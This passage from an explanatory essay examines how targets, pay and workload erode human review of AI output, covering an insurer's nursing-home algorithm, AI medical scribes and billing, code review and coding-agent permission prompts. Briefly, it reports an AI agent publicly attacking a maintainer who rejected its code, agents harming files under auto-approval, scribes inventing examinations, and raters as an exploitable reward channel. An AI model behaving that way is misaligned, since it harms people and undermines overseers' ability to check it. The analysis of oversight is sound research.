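Insurers still have a reason to set some kind of target. For decades, nursing homes made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, and many patients would rather be at home, where the risk of infection is lower. A coordinator with no target loses nothing by approving a needless week at the insurer's expense. Several former employees found nH Predict useful and objected only to how managers applied it. The 1 per cent rule is flawed because it counts necessary and needless days the same. To reduce only the needless days, an insurer could grade coordinators on whether independent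 clinicians who reassessed a sample of patients agreed with them.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023. The plaintiffs' *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used the 1 per cent target to limit its employees' discretion and disciplines and fires those who deviate.

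UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies that paragraph outright. The paragraph also makes claims about the company's intentions and about dismissals, so the denial doesn't necessarily mean there was no target. A company spokesperson had discussed the target with STAT in 2023.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law pre-empts them. He let two contract claims continue, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A coordinator graded on agreement with the AI is still clinical staff, and a physician still signs the denial. The plaintiffs may therefore have to persuade the court that a person can sign a decision without really making it.

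The plaintiffs' best evidence may come from the company's personnel records. In its March 2026 *Order*, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents dating back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and physicians who make recommendations about this kind of care. These may reveal less than the plaintiffs hope. A personnel director said in a declaration filed with UnitedHealth Group's memorandum that the files leave out managers' notes and generally record a dismissal only as a code, such as "involuntary".

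The same order cites an October 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the former employees' accounts. But naviHealth brought new staff, procedures and coverage rules as well as an algorithm, and the increase began before the 1 per cent target existed, so the increase can't show how much the target contributed.

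No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. The court has also not certified a class, which the plaintiffs need to sue on behalf of other patients. Magistrate Judge Elkins gave them until 31 December 2026 to request certification and expected the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may have changed. In September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and asked both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines (*Minute Entry*, 2026), and Georgetown Law's list of filings shows another scheduling order on 18 September.

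### What Medicare now requires

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates these insurers, did not wait for the courts to act. Since January 2024, its rules have required insurers to base decisions about whether care is necessary on the individual patient's circumstances, and insurers may not rely on an algorithm that ignores them. CMS told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but may not stop paying based on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must reassess the patient first. CMS also announced audits, and it can fine insurers or stop them from enrolling new members, though it rarely does the latter.

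In November 2023, a few weeks before the rule took effect, naviHealth withdrew internal restrictions that had kept its front-line reviewers from approving rehabilitation for most people who lived permanently in nursing homes. Reviewers had been required to send those requests to a physician. The company said an internal review, not pressure from regulators, had prompted the change. CMS proposed further safeguards for AI in Medicare Advantage in November 2024 but left them out of the final rule it issued in April 2025.

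The 2024 rule covers the grounds for a decision but not how an insurer grades its reviewers. Suppose a coordinator reassesses a patient, sees that he needs another week, and does not request it because her average is already too high. The file will show that a qualified clinician reassessed him before payment stopped, so an auditor who reads only that file will have trouble distinguishing it from the file of an honest review.

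### How the target makes the prediction look accurate

An agreement target can also hide the errors that reviewers are there to catch. This begins when managers treat a prediction of what will probably happen as a target for staff. Each disagreement then counts against the reviewer, so reviewers disagree less often. The organization's records show more cases ending as predicted, and anyone who later compares the predictions with those records will conclude that the software is very good.

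In this invented example, nH Predict allots 100 patients 17 days each. Sixty are ready to leave on day 17, and the other 40 need five more days. The table compares the results when coordinators obtain every extension patients need with the results when they obtain only as many as a 1 per cent target allows.

| | Every needed extension | Extensions within the target |
|---|---|---|
| Stays extended | 40 | 3 |
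| Total days | 1,900 | 1,715 |
| Overrun against the prediction | 11.8% | 0.9% |
| Stays that end on the predicted day | 60 | 97 |
| Patients who leave too early | 0 | 37 |
| Average stay in the records | 19 days | 17.15 days |

The software is equally wrong in both columns, but in the second it appears to be right for 97 out of 100 patients. If the company retrains it on the records in the second column, it will keep predicting about 17 days, whereas the records in the first would have taught it to predict 19.

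The evidence for these steps varies in strength. Internal documents show that the prediction became a target. Former employees say coordinators faced consequences for disagreeing with it, which the company disputes. Nobody has published records showing how many extensions coordinators stopped requesting. naviHealth says its database includes other Medicare Advantage members but has not said exactly where the data comes from, so it is also unknown whether the shortened stays are fed back into nH Predict.

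Even if the algorithm is never retrained, the length of past stays is a poor guide to what patients need. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, pointed out to Ross and Herman that people also leave nursing homes because they can't pay or because their insurance is bad. An algorithm trained on their stays will count those early departures as quick recoveries.

Appeals could expose the hidden errors, because an outside contractor with no length-of-stay target decides them. The plaintiffs in the Lokken case allege that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,982 would stand. Potter traces the widely quoted claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" to this reversal rate, which can't support it because patients with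 strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The denials that nobody appealed aren't evidence of accuracy either.

naviHealth's managers put pressure on this check as well. Lynch said that her supervisor told her that her patients appealed too often. Another former coordinator had instructions to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could start the next review. She said that almost all of these patients soon received another denial. A coordinator who privately thought a patient should stay could therefore do badly on two measures, once if she asked for more days and again if the patient appealed.

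### Software that makes it easier to agree

At naviHealth, the employer set the target. A supplier can also design its product to discourage users from disagreeing with it, as the US Justice Department accused RealPage of doing. RealPage's software recommends rents to landlords. The department and several states sued the company in August 2024, alleging that it helped competing landlords keep rents high by pooling their confidential data.

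According to the complaint, a property manager could accept the recommended rents in bulk or have the software accept them automatically. To charge something else, she had to give a business reason, which a pricing adviser could challenge, taking the disagreement to her superior. RealPage also allegedly monitored how often its clients accepted its recommendations. Marta's paperwork likewise makes disagreeing more work than agreeing.

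RealPage denied wrongdoing and said its customers were free to reject its recommendations and often did. That is a reasonable defence against the claim that the software dictated rents, but it does not show whether property managers would have rejected more recommendations if refusing had been as easy as accepting.

The complaint also says that the software used data from signed leases to recommend rents to other landlords. A rent that a manager accepted to avoid an argument could then become evidence of what renters would pay. In the nursing-home example, the records confirm the same company's predictions, but here one landlord's reluctance to override the software could raise the rents it recommends to others.

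In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, in which the company admitted no wrongdoing. Any confidential lease data RealPage uses to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old, and the company would have to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts. With older data, one landlord's decisions take longer to affect the recommendations another landlord receives. Because this is an antitrust case, most of the terms concern information sharing between competitors, so it offers limited guidance on protecting the person who has to decide whether to override a recommendation.

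### Where staff kept overriding

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, kept disagreeing with an algorithm for years. In 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to score each report of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. A call screener considers the score along with what the caller said and recommends whether to investigate. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides that default.

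For a time, a fault in the tool made it calculate some scores from incorrect data, which created a natural test of whether the screeners were checking them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the ones they should have seen. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they could not see the correct one. An agreement target would have penalized them for overriding those wrong scores.

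*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that if the county had followed the algorithm alone, the rate of investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points. The smaller gap shows that workers overrode the algorithm often enough to change the overall result, though it does not prove that each override was right.

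Allegheny County workers' reasons for disagreeing with the tool were mostly about information. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) drew on observations of the workers and interviews with them. They had information about families that the tool lacked, and had formed their own beliefs about what it could and couldn't do. They also wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted removal over two years. But the study found that pressure from the organization also affected how they used the score.

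Information can't be the whole explanation, because naviHealth's coordinators spoke to patients and read their charts. Some of them kept disagreeing. In 2021 coordinators in at least two states objected when the company stopped paying for the care of patients they had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Some of these patients still needed days of intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare defines as skilled care. In those cases the coordinators could point to a written rule that plainly applied, which was firmer support than their own judgement.

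naviHealth's physicians rejected coordinators' recommendations, and a supervisor told staff that one of these physicians "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth said that it was unaware of the complaints and that it trains its physicians to read every document in a case. In Allegheny, a screener who had a good reason to disagree could often change what happened to the family, but a naviHealth coordinator could spend time on a request, worsen her own figures by making it, and still see the patient sent home.

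## Reviewers who earn more when they accept the AI's output

Doctors who use AI scribes usually have no agreement target like naviHealth's, but some can earn more by accepting what the software wrote. Technology workers have a similar conflict of interest when their pay rises with their product's engagement.

An AI scribe records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the medical note. The doctor then reviews the draft for accuracy (GAO, *AI for Medical Notes and Coding*, 2026) and signs it. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 32 per cent of the 141 scribe users said they saw errors often or always. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* cites cases in which scribes left out important symptoms or described physical examinations that never took place.

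### How a fuller note raises the payment

American doctors bill most office visits at one of five levels. The level depends on how long the visit took or how complex the doctor's decisions were, and the doctor's note has to support it. Each level is worth a certain number of relative value units (RVUs). The total combines units for the doctor's work, the practice's expenses and the cost of liability, according to DHInsights' *AI scribes can boost RVUs and revenue* (2026). Medicare multiplies the total by a dollar rate, which was about $32 in 2025. According to Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*, employers also use RVUs to help set doctors' pay.

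In this invented example, Dr Novak sees a man about his knee. He mentions his diabetes in passing, and the scribe's draft includes a false sentence saying that she reviewed it and adjusted his treatment. That sentence raises the visit from level three to level four, and the insurer's payment from $100 to $130. The higher level carries half an RVU more of physician work, and her contract pays her $40 per RVU. Deleting the sentence will therefore cost her $20 and her clinic another $10.

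Her pay also encourages some corrections. If the scribe had left out a treatment she did change, adding it would earn her $20. She therefore has a financial reason to look for omissions and overlook additions, so the errors left after her review will tend to raise the bill. In the earlier formula, her burden of overriding, *c*, is positive for additions and negative for omissions.

Other factors weaken a doctor's incentive to accept a longer AI-drafted note. A doctor who signs a false note risks prosecution, and that fear may lead some doctors to bill too little. Many clinics also employ medical coders, who choose the billing codes after the doctor has signed, so she may not know how much a sentence adds to the bill. The conflict of interest is stronger when the AI scribe suggests a code alongside the draft. Paying the doctor a salary that didn't depend on billing codes would remove her personal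 gain, but her clinic would still earn more from the longer note.

The clinic also chooses which scribe to buy. In NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*, Hannah Neprash, a health researcher at the University of Minnesota, puts the price at $300 to $500 per user per month, or $3,600 to $6,000 a year. A clinic may want to recover that through higher billing. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) describes a shift in suppliers' marketing from saving doctors' time to raising revenue. One company already gives doctors a basic scribe free, so its rivals have to compete on something other than transcription, such as how well their notes support higher billing codes. If clinics keep buying the products that bring in the most money, the market will favour notes that are profitable to approve. This would be selected influence, even if no supplier trained a model to raise bills.

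### Three analyses of billing

Three analyses have looked for a change in billing as AI scribes spread. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) studied doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, published in *JAMA Network Open*. Trilliant Health, a market research company, examined six health systems in *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) examined hospital admissions in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, a brief from Blue Health Intelligence, a data company that works with the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers.

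| | Holmgren and colleagues | Trilliant Health | Wennberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care studied | Outpatient visits at UCSF | Outpatient visits at six health systems | Hospital admissions of privately insured patients |
| Period | January 2023 to April 2025 | 2018 to 2024 | April 2022 to March 2025 |
| Evidence of AI use | Each doctor's access to a scribe | Public announcements by the health systems | Timing of AI adoption across the industry |
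| Comparison group | Doctors without a scribe | None | Hospitals where complex codes grew more slowly |
| Backing | Partly a private gift to UCSF from Ken and Kathy Hao | The company's own research; its main customers are hospitals | Research by the insurers' data partner |

The UCSF study has the strongest design because it compares changes among 698 doctors who adopted a scribe with changes over the same weeks among 867 who did not. Across about 1.2 million visits, adopters gained 1.81 RVUs and 0.80 visits a week relative to the others. At Medicare's 2025 rates, the extra RVUs are worth $3,044 a year per doctor. But doctors chose whether to use a scribe, and those who did may have differed from the others in ways the study could not adjust for.

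UCSF reports that RVUs rose by 5.8 per cent and visits by 2.8 per cent. Those percentages imply that doctors started with about 31 RVUs and 29 visits a week, or 1.1 RVUs per visit. At that rate, the 0.80 extra visits would account for about 0.9 RVUs, or half the increase. The other half, worth roughly $1,500 a year, came from billing more per visit, either because doctors did more or because they coded the same work at a higher level.

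Holmgren and colleagues found no difference in how often insurers denied the claims. This is weak evidence that the codes were right. An insurer that checks Dr Novak's claim against the note will find support for level four, because the note contains the false sentence.

A larger study suggests a smaller effect. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic centres, including UCSF. Those who adopted AI scribes made 0.49 more visits a week and brought in an estimated $167 more a month from visits. Two extra visits a month at about $80 each would account for all of that money, so coding need not have changed. Some health systems report much larger gains. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, cites one where revenue rose by $1,004 per provider a month, about four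 times the UCSF figure.

Trilliant Health's figures show larger increases but are harder to attribute to scribes. At the six health systems, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for returning patients between 2018 and 2024. But scribes spread mainly towards the end of that period, and in 2021 new rules changed how doctors choose a level. Trilliant Health's earlier research found that the share of returning patients' visits billed at level four in physicians' offices rose from 38.5 to 45.0 per cent between 2018 and 2023, so billing levels were rising well beyond these six systems. Allison Oakes, the company's research chief, said in Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* that the systems adopted scribes at different times and that the aim was to find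 a broad signal.

Wennberg and colleagues studied a different kind of payment, in which an insurer pays a hospital a fixed amount for most admissions, with a higher amount if the patient has complications. At the tenth of hospitals where the share of admissions coded as complex grew fastest, that share rose from 46.8 to 59.8 per cent. At the rest, it rose from 51.2 to 55.4 per cent. Some of that difference is expected because the researchers chose the first group for its growth. They infer the role of AI from timing, and their brief covers both scribes and software that searches records for billable diagnoses. In hospitals, the person who accepts the AI's suggestion may be a coder whose own pay doesn't depend on it.

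### Better records or inflated codes

Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a research organization, told STAT that insurers, investors and health systems all agreed in private that AI scribes raise billing (Trang, 2026). They disagree about whether the higher billing codes are correct.

Doctors often write their notes hours after a visit and forget some details. A scribe can restore those details, and the higher bill then reflects work that the doctor always did. Riverside Health, a health system in Virginia, reported 11 per cent more RVUs after adopting a scribe, with no increase in visits. Its information chief, Charles Frazier, told Healthcare Brew that a doctor might discuss a patient's history of lung disease and forget to write it down. Patients may also be sicker than before. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that a standard measure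 of illness among hospital patients rose by about 5 per cent between 2019 and 2024, although such measures are partly based on hospitals' own codes.

Trilliant Health prefers this explanation, partly because it thinks fraud across unrelated health systems would require some kind of conspiracy. That may be true of deliberate fraud, but codes can become inflated without anyone intending fraud. All six systems earn more from higher codes, so each has a reason to accept drafts that err toward higher codes, even if it has no contact with the others.

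The best evidence of inflation comes from maternity wards. Wennberg and colleagues studied anaemia after heavy bleeding, a diagnosis that raises the payment for a birth. At hospitals where the diagnosis grew fastest, its share of maternity admissions rose from 4.0 to 12.3 per cent, compared with a rise from 7.9 to 8.2 per cent at the others. The fast-growing group started at about half the rate of the rest, so part of its rise could be a correction of earlier under-recording. But better recording alone would probably have raised its rate only to about 8 per cent.

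The brief also reports that transfusions, a common treatment for this anaemia, rose by half at the fast-growing hospitals, from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of admissions, while the diagnosis tripled. An insurer, using its own obstetrician, audited an extreme case, a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 per cent of maternity admissions. Fewer than 20 per cent of the cases examined met the clinical criteria. The audit is good evidence that this system overcoded, but much weaker evidence about scribes in general, because it covered only one system and did not trace the diagnoses to an AI tool.

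Higher codes can be a problem even when they are accurate. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) warns that more complete billing would still push up health spending. Patients pay part of this. In a January 2026 *JAMA Health Forum* viewpoint funded by the NIHCM Foundation, Neprash and Paige Nong set out some of the risks. In her interview, Neprash gives the example of a routine check-up that a scribe's note turns into a visit about a medical problem, which the patient learns of only when the bill arrives. She also argues that the evidence is not yet good enough to show how much of any extra spending is valuable care and how much is upcoding, meaning billing at a higher level than the care justifies.

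Claims data cannot show whether an AI scribe corrects underbilling or inflates bills. Suppose doctors bill 38 of every 100 visits at level four without a scribe and 46 with one. If expert coders listened to recordings of the visits with a scribe and found that 45 deserved level four, the scribe would mostly have corrected underbilling, but if they found that only 38 did, the extra eight would be inflated.

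A trial could tell the two apart by recording every visit and giving the AI's draft to a randomly chosen half of the doctors, so that doctors do not choose for themselves whether to get it. Coders who did not know which doctors had received drafts would then assign a level to each visit from the recording and compare it with the bill. They would need to compare visits one by one, because an overbilled visit and an underbilled one cancel out in the totals.

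Such a trial is feasible, since Rotenstein and colleagues cite two randomized trials of scribes, reporting their results as time saved. Auditing past visits is harder because some scribes keep no recordings, according to GAO. Recordings also miss silent work, such as examining a patient or reading test results, so the coders would need records of that work too.

### Insurers that lower codes automatically

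Some insurers have responded without waiting for better evidence. According to Dai and colleagues, Cigna began automatically lowering many level-four and level-five claims by one level in October 2025 unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level. The American Hospital Association complains that insurers often make such cuts without reading the medical record, which forces hospitals into expensive appeals. It adds that the same insurers describe their members as sicker when that raises the payments they receive. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays an insurer more for members with more recorded illnesses.

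Automatic cuts reduce the temptation to accept an inflated note. If an insurer lowered half of all level-four claims at random, and Dr Novak's pay followed the lower code, she would gain an average of $10 instead of $20 by leaving in the false sentence. But she would also lose an average of $10 on every visit that really was level four. Because the cuts reduce her pay equally for honest and inflated notes, they give her no reason to check which kind she is signing.

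Doctors may also find it harder to refuse AI scribes. Dai and colleagues expect insurers to lower their basic rates as billing codes rise, which would leave doctors without scribes earning less for the same work. They recommend random audits that compare the recording with the signed note, and they want health systems to turn off any feature that accepts the AI's suggestions automatically. Such an audit could penalize Dr Novak for the false sentence without reducing her pay for accurate notes.

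### Whether the money changes the checking

These studies measure visits, time or bills, not whether doctors check drafts less carefully because they gain from accepting them. Billing could rise even if every doctor read every line, and a doctor on a fixed salary could sign an inflated note because she was tired or trusted the software.

To isolate the effect of pay, researchers could give doctors practice notes with planted errors, half of which raise the billing level and half of which lower it, and compare doctors on fixed salaries with doctors paid per relative value unit (RVU). Suppose the salaried doctors catch 70 per cent of both kinds. If the doctors paid per RVU catch 70 per cent of the errors that lower the bill but only 50 per cent of those that raise it, money is probably affecting what they correct. If they catch 50 per cent of both, the more likely cause is haste, since payment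 per RVU also rewards seeing more patients.

Researchers would have to tie real pay to the practice notes, for example through a bonus calculated from the codes the notes support. They would also need to assign the pay schemes at random, because doctors who choose payment by the RVU may already work differently from those who choose a salary.

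## AI output that sets the reviewer's workload

Reviewers can have good reason to rush even when their pay doesn't depend on what they approve. Marta spends about ten minutes confirming each of her 800 claims a month, or about 133 hours. If a faster AI system lets the insurer send her 1,600 claims a month and her hours stay the same, she has five minutes for each. She could keep spending ten, but then 800 claims would be waiting after the first month and 1,600 after the second. To avoid both the rush and the backlog, someone would have to decide that half the claims no longer need human review.

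The longer queue also means that each override puts Marta twice as many files behind as before, though her employer has not changed her bonus or paperwork. Changing a recommendation still takes her fifteen minutes longer than confirming one. That was enough time for one and a half files when she spent ten minutes on each, and now that she spends five, it is enough for three.

An AI system can add to a reviewer's load by producing more items, by making each one slower to check, or by asking for approval more often. The total time she needs is

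*nt* + *rs*,

where *n* is the number of items, *t* is the minutes each takes to check, *r* is the number of times the system stops to ask permission, and *s* is the minutes each request takes. Suppose a programmer who supervises a coding agent checks 10 changes a day at 15 minutes each and answers 300 requests at 10 seconds each. That takes 200 minutes. If the agent then produces 20 changes a day and each takes 20 minutes to check, the total rises to 450 minutes, most of a working day.

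### An order to double output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. Output meant the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company between January 2024 and April 2026.

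The average active developer's output did double, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase was common to all developers, so they could not tell how much of it came from AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

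The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle on average.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
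| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers with twice the load probably did not read everything as closely as before, although an approval without comment can follow a careful reading.

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to decision than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They also drew about 9 per cent more comments, but didn't go through more rounds of revision. The 20 per cent figure is based on elapsed time, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading.

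The slowest reviews show the backlog more clearly. Before volume rose, one in ten merged pull requests with a human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall figures recovered mainly because more changes bypassed this kind of review. The company had let the queue grow, let people look less closely, and let some changes through without a person, which were the same three options open to Marta's employer.

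He and colleagues present these trends as a description of one company, with no comparison group. The company introduced automated reviewers during the same period and later approved some changes automatically, so part of the fall in human review was deliberate.

### What a flat revert rate can show

Developers revert a change when they undo it after merging, usually because it caused a problem. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company and did not rise among developers who adopted AI. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature. He et al. treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

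A stable revert rate is reassuring about the code but is weak evidence of how well reviewers are working. Suppose 10 per cent of proposed changes are faulty and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the faults, so 4 in every 100 changes get through with a fault. If a better AI model halves the faults and hurried reviewers catch only 20 per cent of those that remain, 4 in every 100 still get through. The revert rate would stay the same even though reviewers had become a third as likely to catch a fault. Automated review could hide a similar decline by catching faults that people miss.

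A revert also requires someone to notice the fault, trace it to a change and undo that change instead of patching it. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that nobody understands may cause trouble only when someone has to modify it. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss many defects and that developers may have used AI for safer changes. They also estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. Without the company's bug records, they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones introduced by AI.

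Sentinel tasks, added both before and after the volume rises, would measure reviewing more directly.

### Output targets and compulsory AI use

The company's target counted the code that developers merged, not the code they reviewed. Suppose a developer reviews 30 of her colleagues' changes a month. Careful reviews at 45 minutes each take 22.5 hours, while quick approvals at five minutes each take 2.5. If each change of her own takes four hours, reviewing carefully means she produces five fewer a month. It also lowers her colleagues' totals, because their changes wait longer for her approval. She therefore has a reason to approve quickly even if nobody asks her to.

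It is unclear how strongly the target affected individuals at the company, because it applied to the whole organization. Output barely changed when the order came, but it rose as each developer started using AI and then used it more. This suggests that the volume of code put more pressure on reviewers than the order did.

Other employers have made AI use a condition of the job. Shopify, an e-commerce company, called it "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools, as He and colleagues note. Such rules could discourage checking, though differently from output targets. Usage logs often record how much AI-written code a developer accepts. He and colleagues, for example, counted someone as a user of the code editor Cursor in any month when she accepted at least one line from it. If an employer judged its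 staff by similar logs, a developer who read every suggestion and rejected most could appear to be resisting the technology. Neither company's policy is evidence that this has happened.

### Maintainers who cannot keep up

Open-source maintainers, who look after software that anyone can use and modify, can face the same problem even without an employer or a target. curl, a free tool for transferring data, is part of phones, cars and most other connected devices. In 2019 the project began offering rewards for reports of security holes, and for several years more than 15 per cent of the reports described a real one. In 2025, as AI-written reports multiplied, the share fell below 5 per cent, so maintainers had to work through more than 20 reports, on average, to find one real vulnerability.

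Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, asked people who submitted reports to declare whether they had used AI. According to the Linux news site LWN, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned some reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Curl then stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

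The junk reports then disappeared, but the workload remained. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that by April reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and that 15 to 16 per cent of them described real vulnerabilities. When someone online asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending the rewards may also have put off people hoping for easy money, but this happened so close to the change in tooling that it is hard to separate their effects.

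Better reports can mean more work for the people who receive them. Curl was now receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, and the share that were real had risen from under 5% to about 15.5%. Maintainers can close a false report once they have disproved it, but for a real one they also have to write a patch and publish a warning. When Stenberg asked other projects whether they had seen the same trend, people from more than 20, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, said they had. The poll was informal, and projects that had seen the trend were probably more likely to answer.

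curl's next step was to close the queue. The project announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that it would handle no vulnerability reports in July. Afterwards, Stenberg wrote that the maintainers had felt relief within days and had gone back to reviewing features and changes that they had neglected. The flood of security reports had therefore been reducing the attention they gave to other people's code as well. In October he announced a release that would fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them rated high severity. It is unclear whether the pause delayed any of those fixes.

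Marta could not close her queue for a month. Maintainers have more freedom to refuse work, but refusing can cause other problems. For example, an AI agent publicly attacked a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib who had rejected its code.

The evidence from review rates in open-source AI projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations on GitHub. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30 per cent. Their rate had been only about 50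 per cent in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI use, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

### Asking for permission too often

Coding agents also interrupt people during a task to ask permission to run a command, change a file or install a package. After enough of these requests, people may stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. The programmer in the earlier example would need five hours to check her 300 requests properly, at a minute each.

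Many people respond to frequent approval requests by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and in 80 of them automatic approval contributed to the problem. Some users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, the requests included too little information about what people were approving. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

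Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the real share may be higher, since people may not notice or admit it. But 77 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. They seem to save their attention for requests that look dangerous, so they could miss a dangerous request that looks routine.

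People who approve more requests automatically can still oversee an agent's work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have decided that watching the work was a better use of their time than responding to approval requests.

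Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests. That figure alone doesn't prove fatigue, because most requests are probably harmless. In a more informative test, people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent, according to the software company Hyrax, which summarized Anthropic's results. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent.

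According to the same summary, users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Plans come up less often than permission requests and give the user more to judge, so people may still check carefully when they have fewer, larger decisions to review. Anthropic used its results to justify making automatic approval the default on several of its subscription plans in August 2026. It also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and it reports that business customers who use automatic approval ship about 25 per cent more pull requests.

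Attention may also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents over seven months. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about all code.

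Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the rise in reviewers' approvals of agents' code better than justified trust does, partly because comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent between people's earliest and latest reviews. That drop is weak evidence, because reviewers often comment when they object to something, and a reviewer who objects less will comment less even if she reads just as closely. The researchers also did not measure whether the agents' code improved. If it did, approving more of it would have been reasonable.

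### When a tired approval becomes training data

A hasty approval can also affect the next version of the system, through the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe. They call the human rater a potentially "exploitable part of the reward channel".

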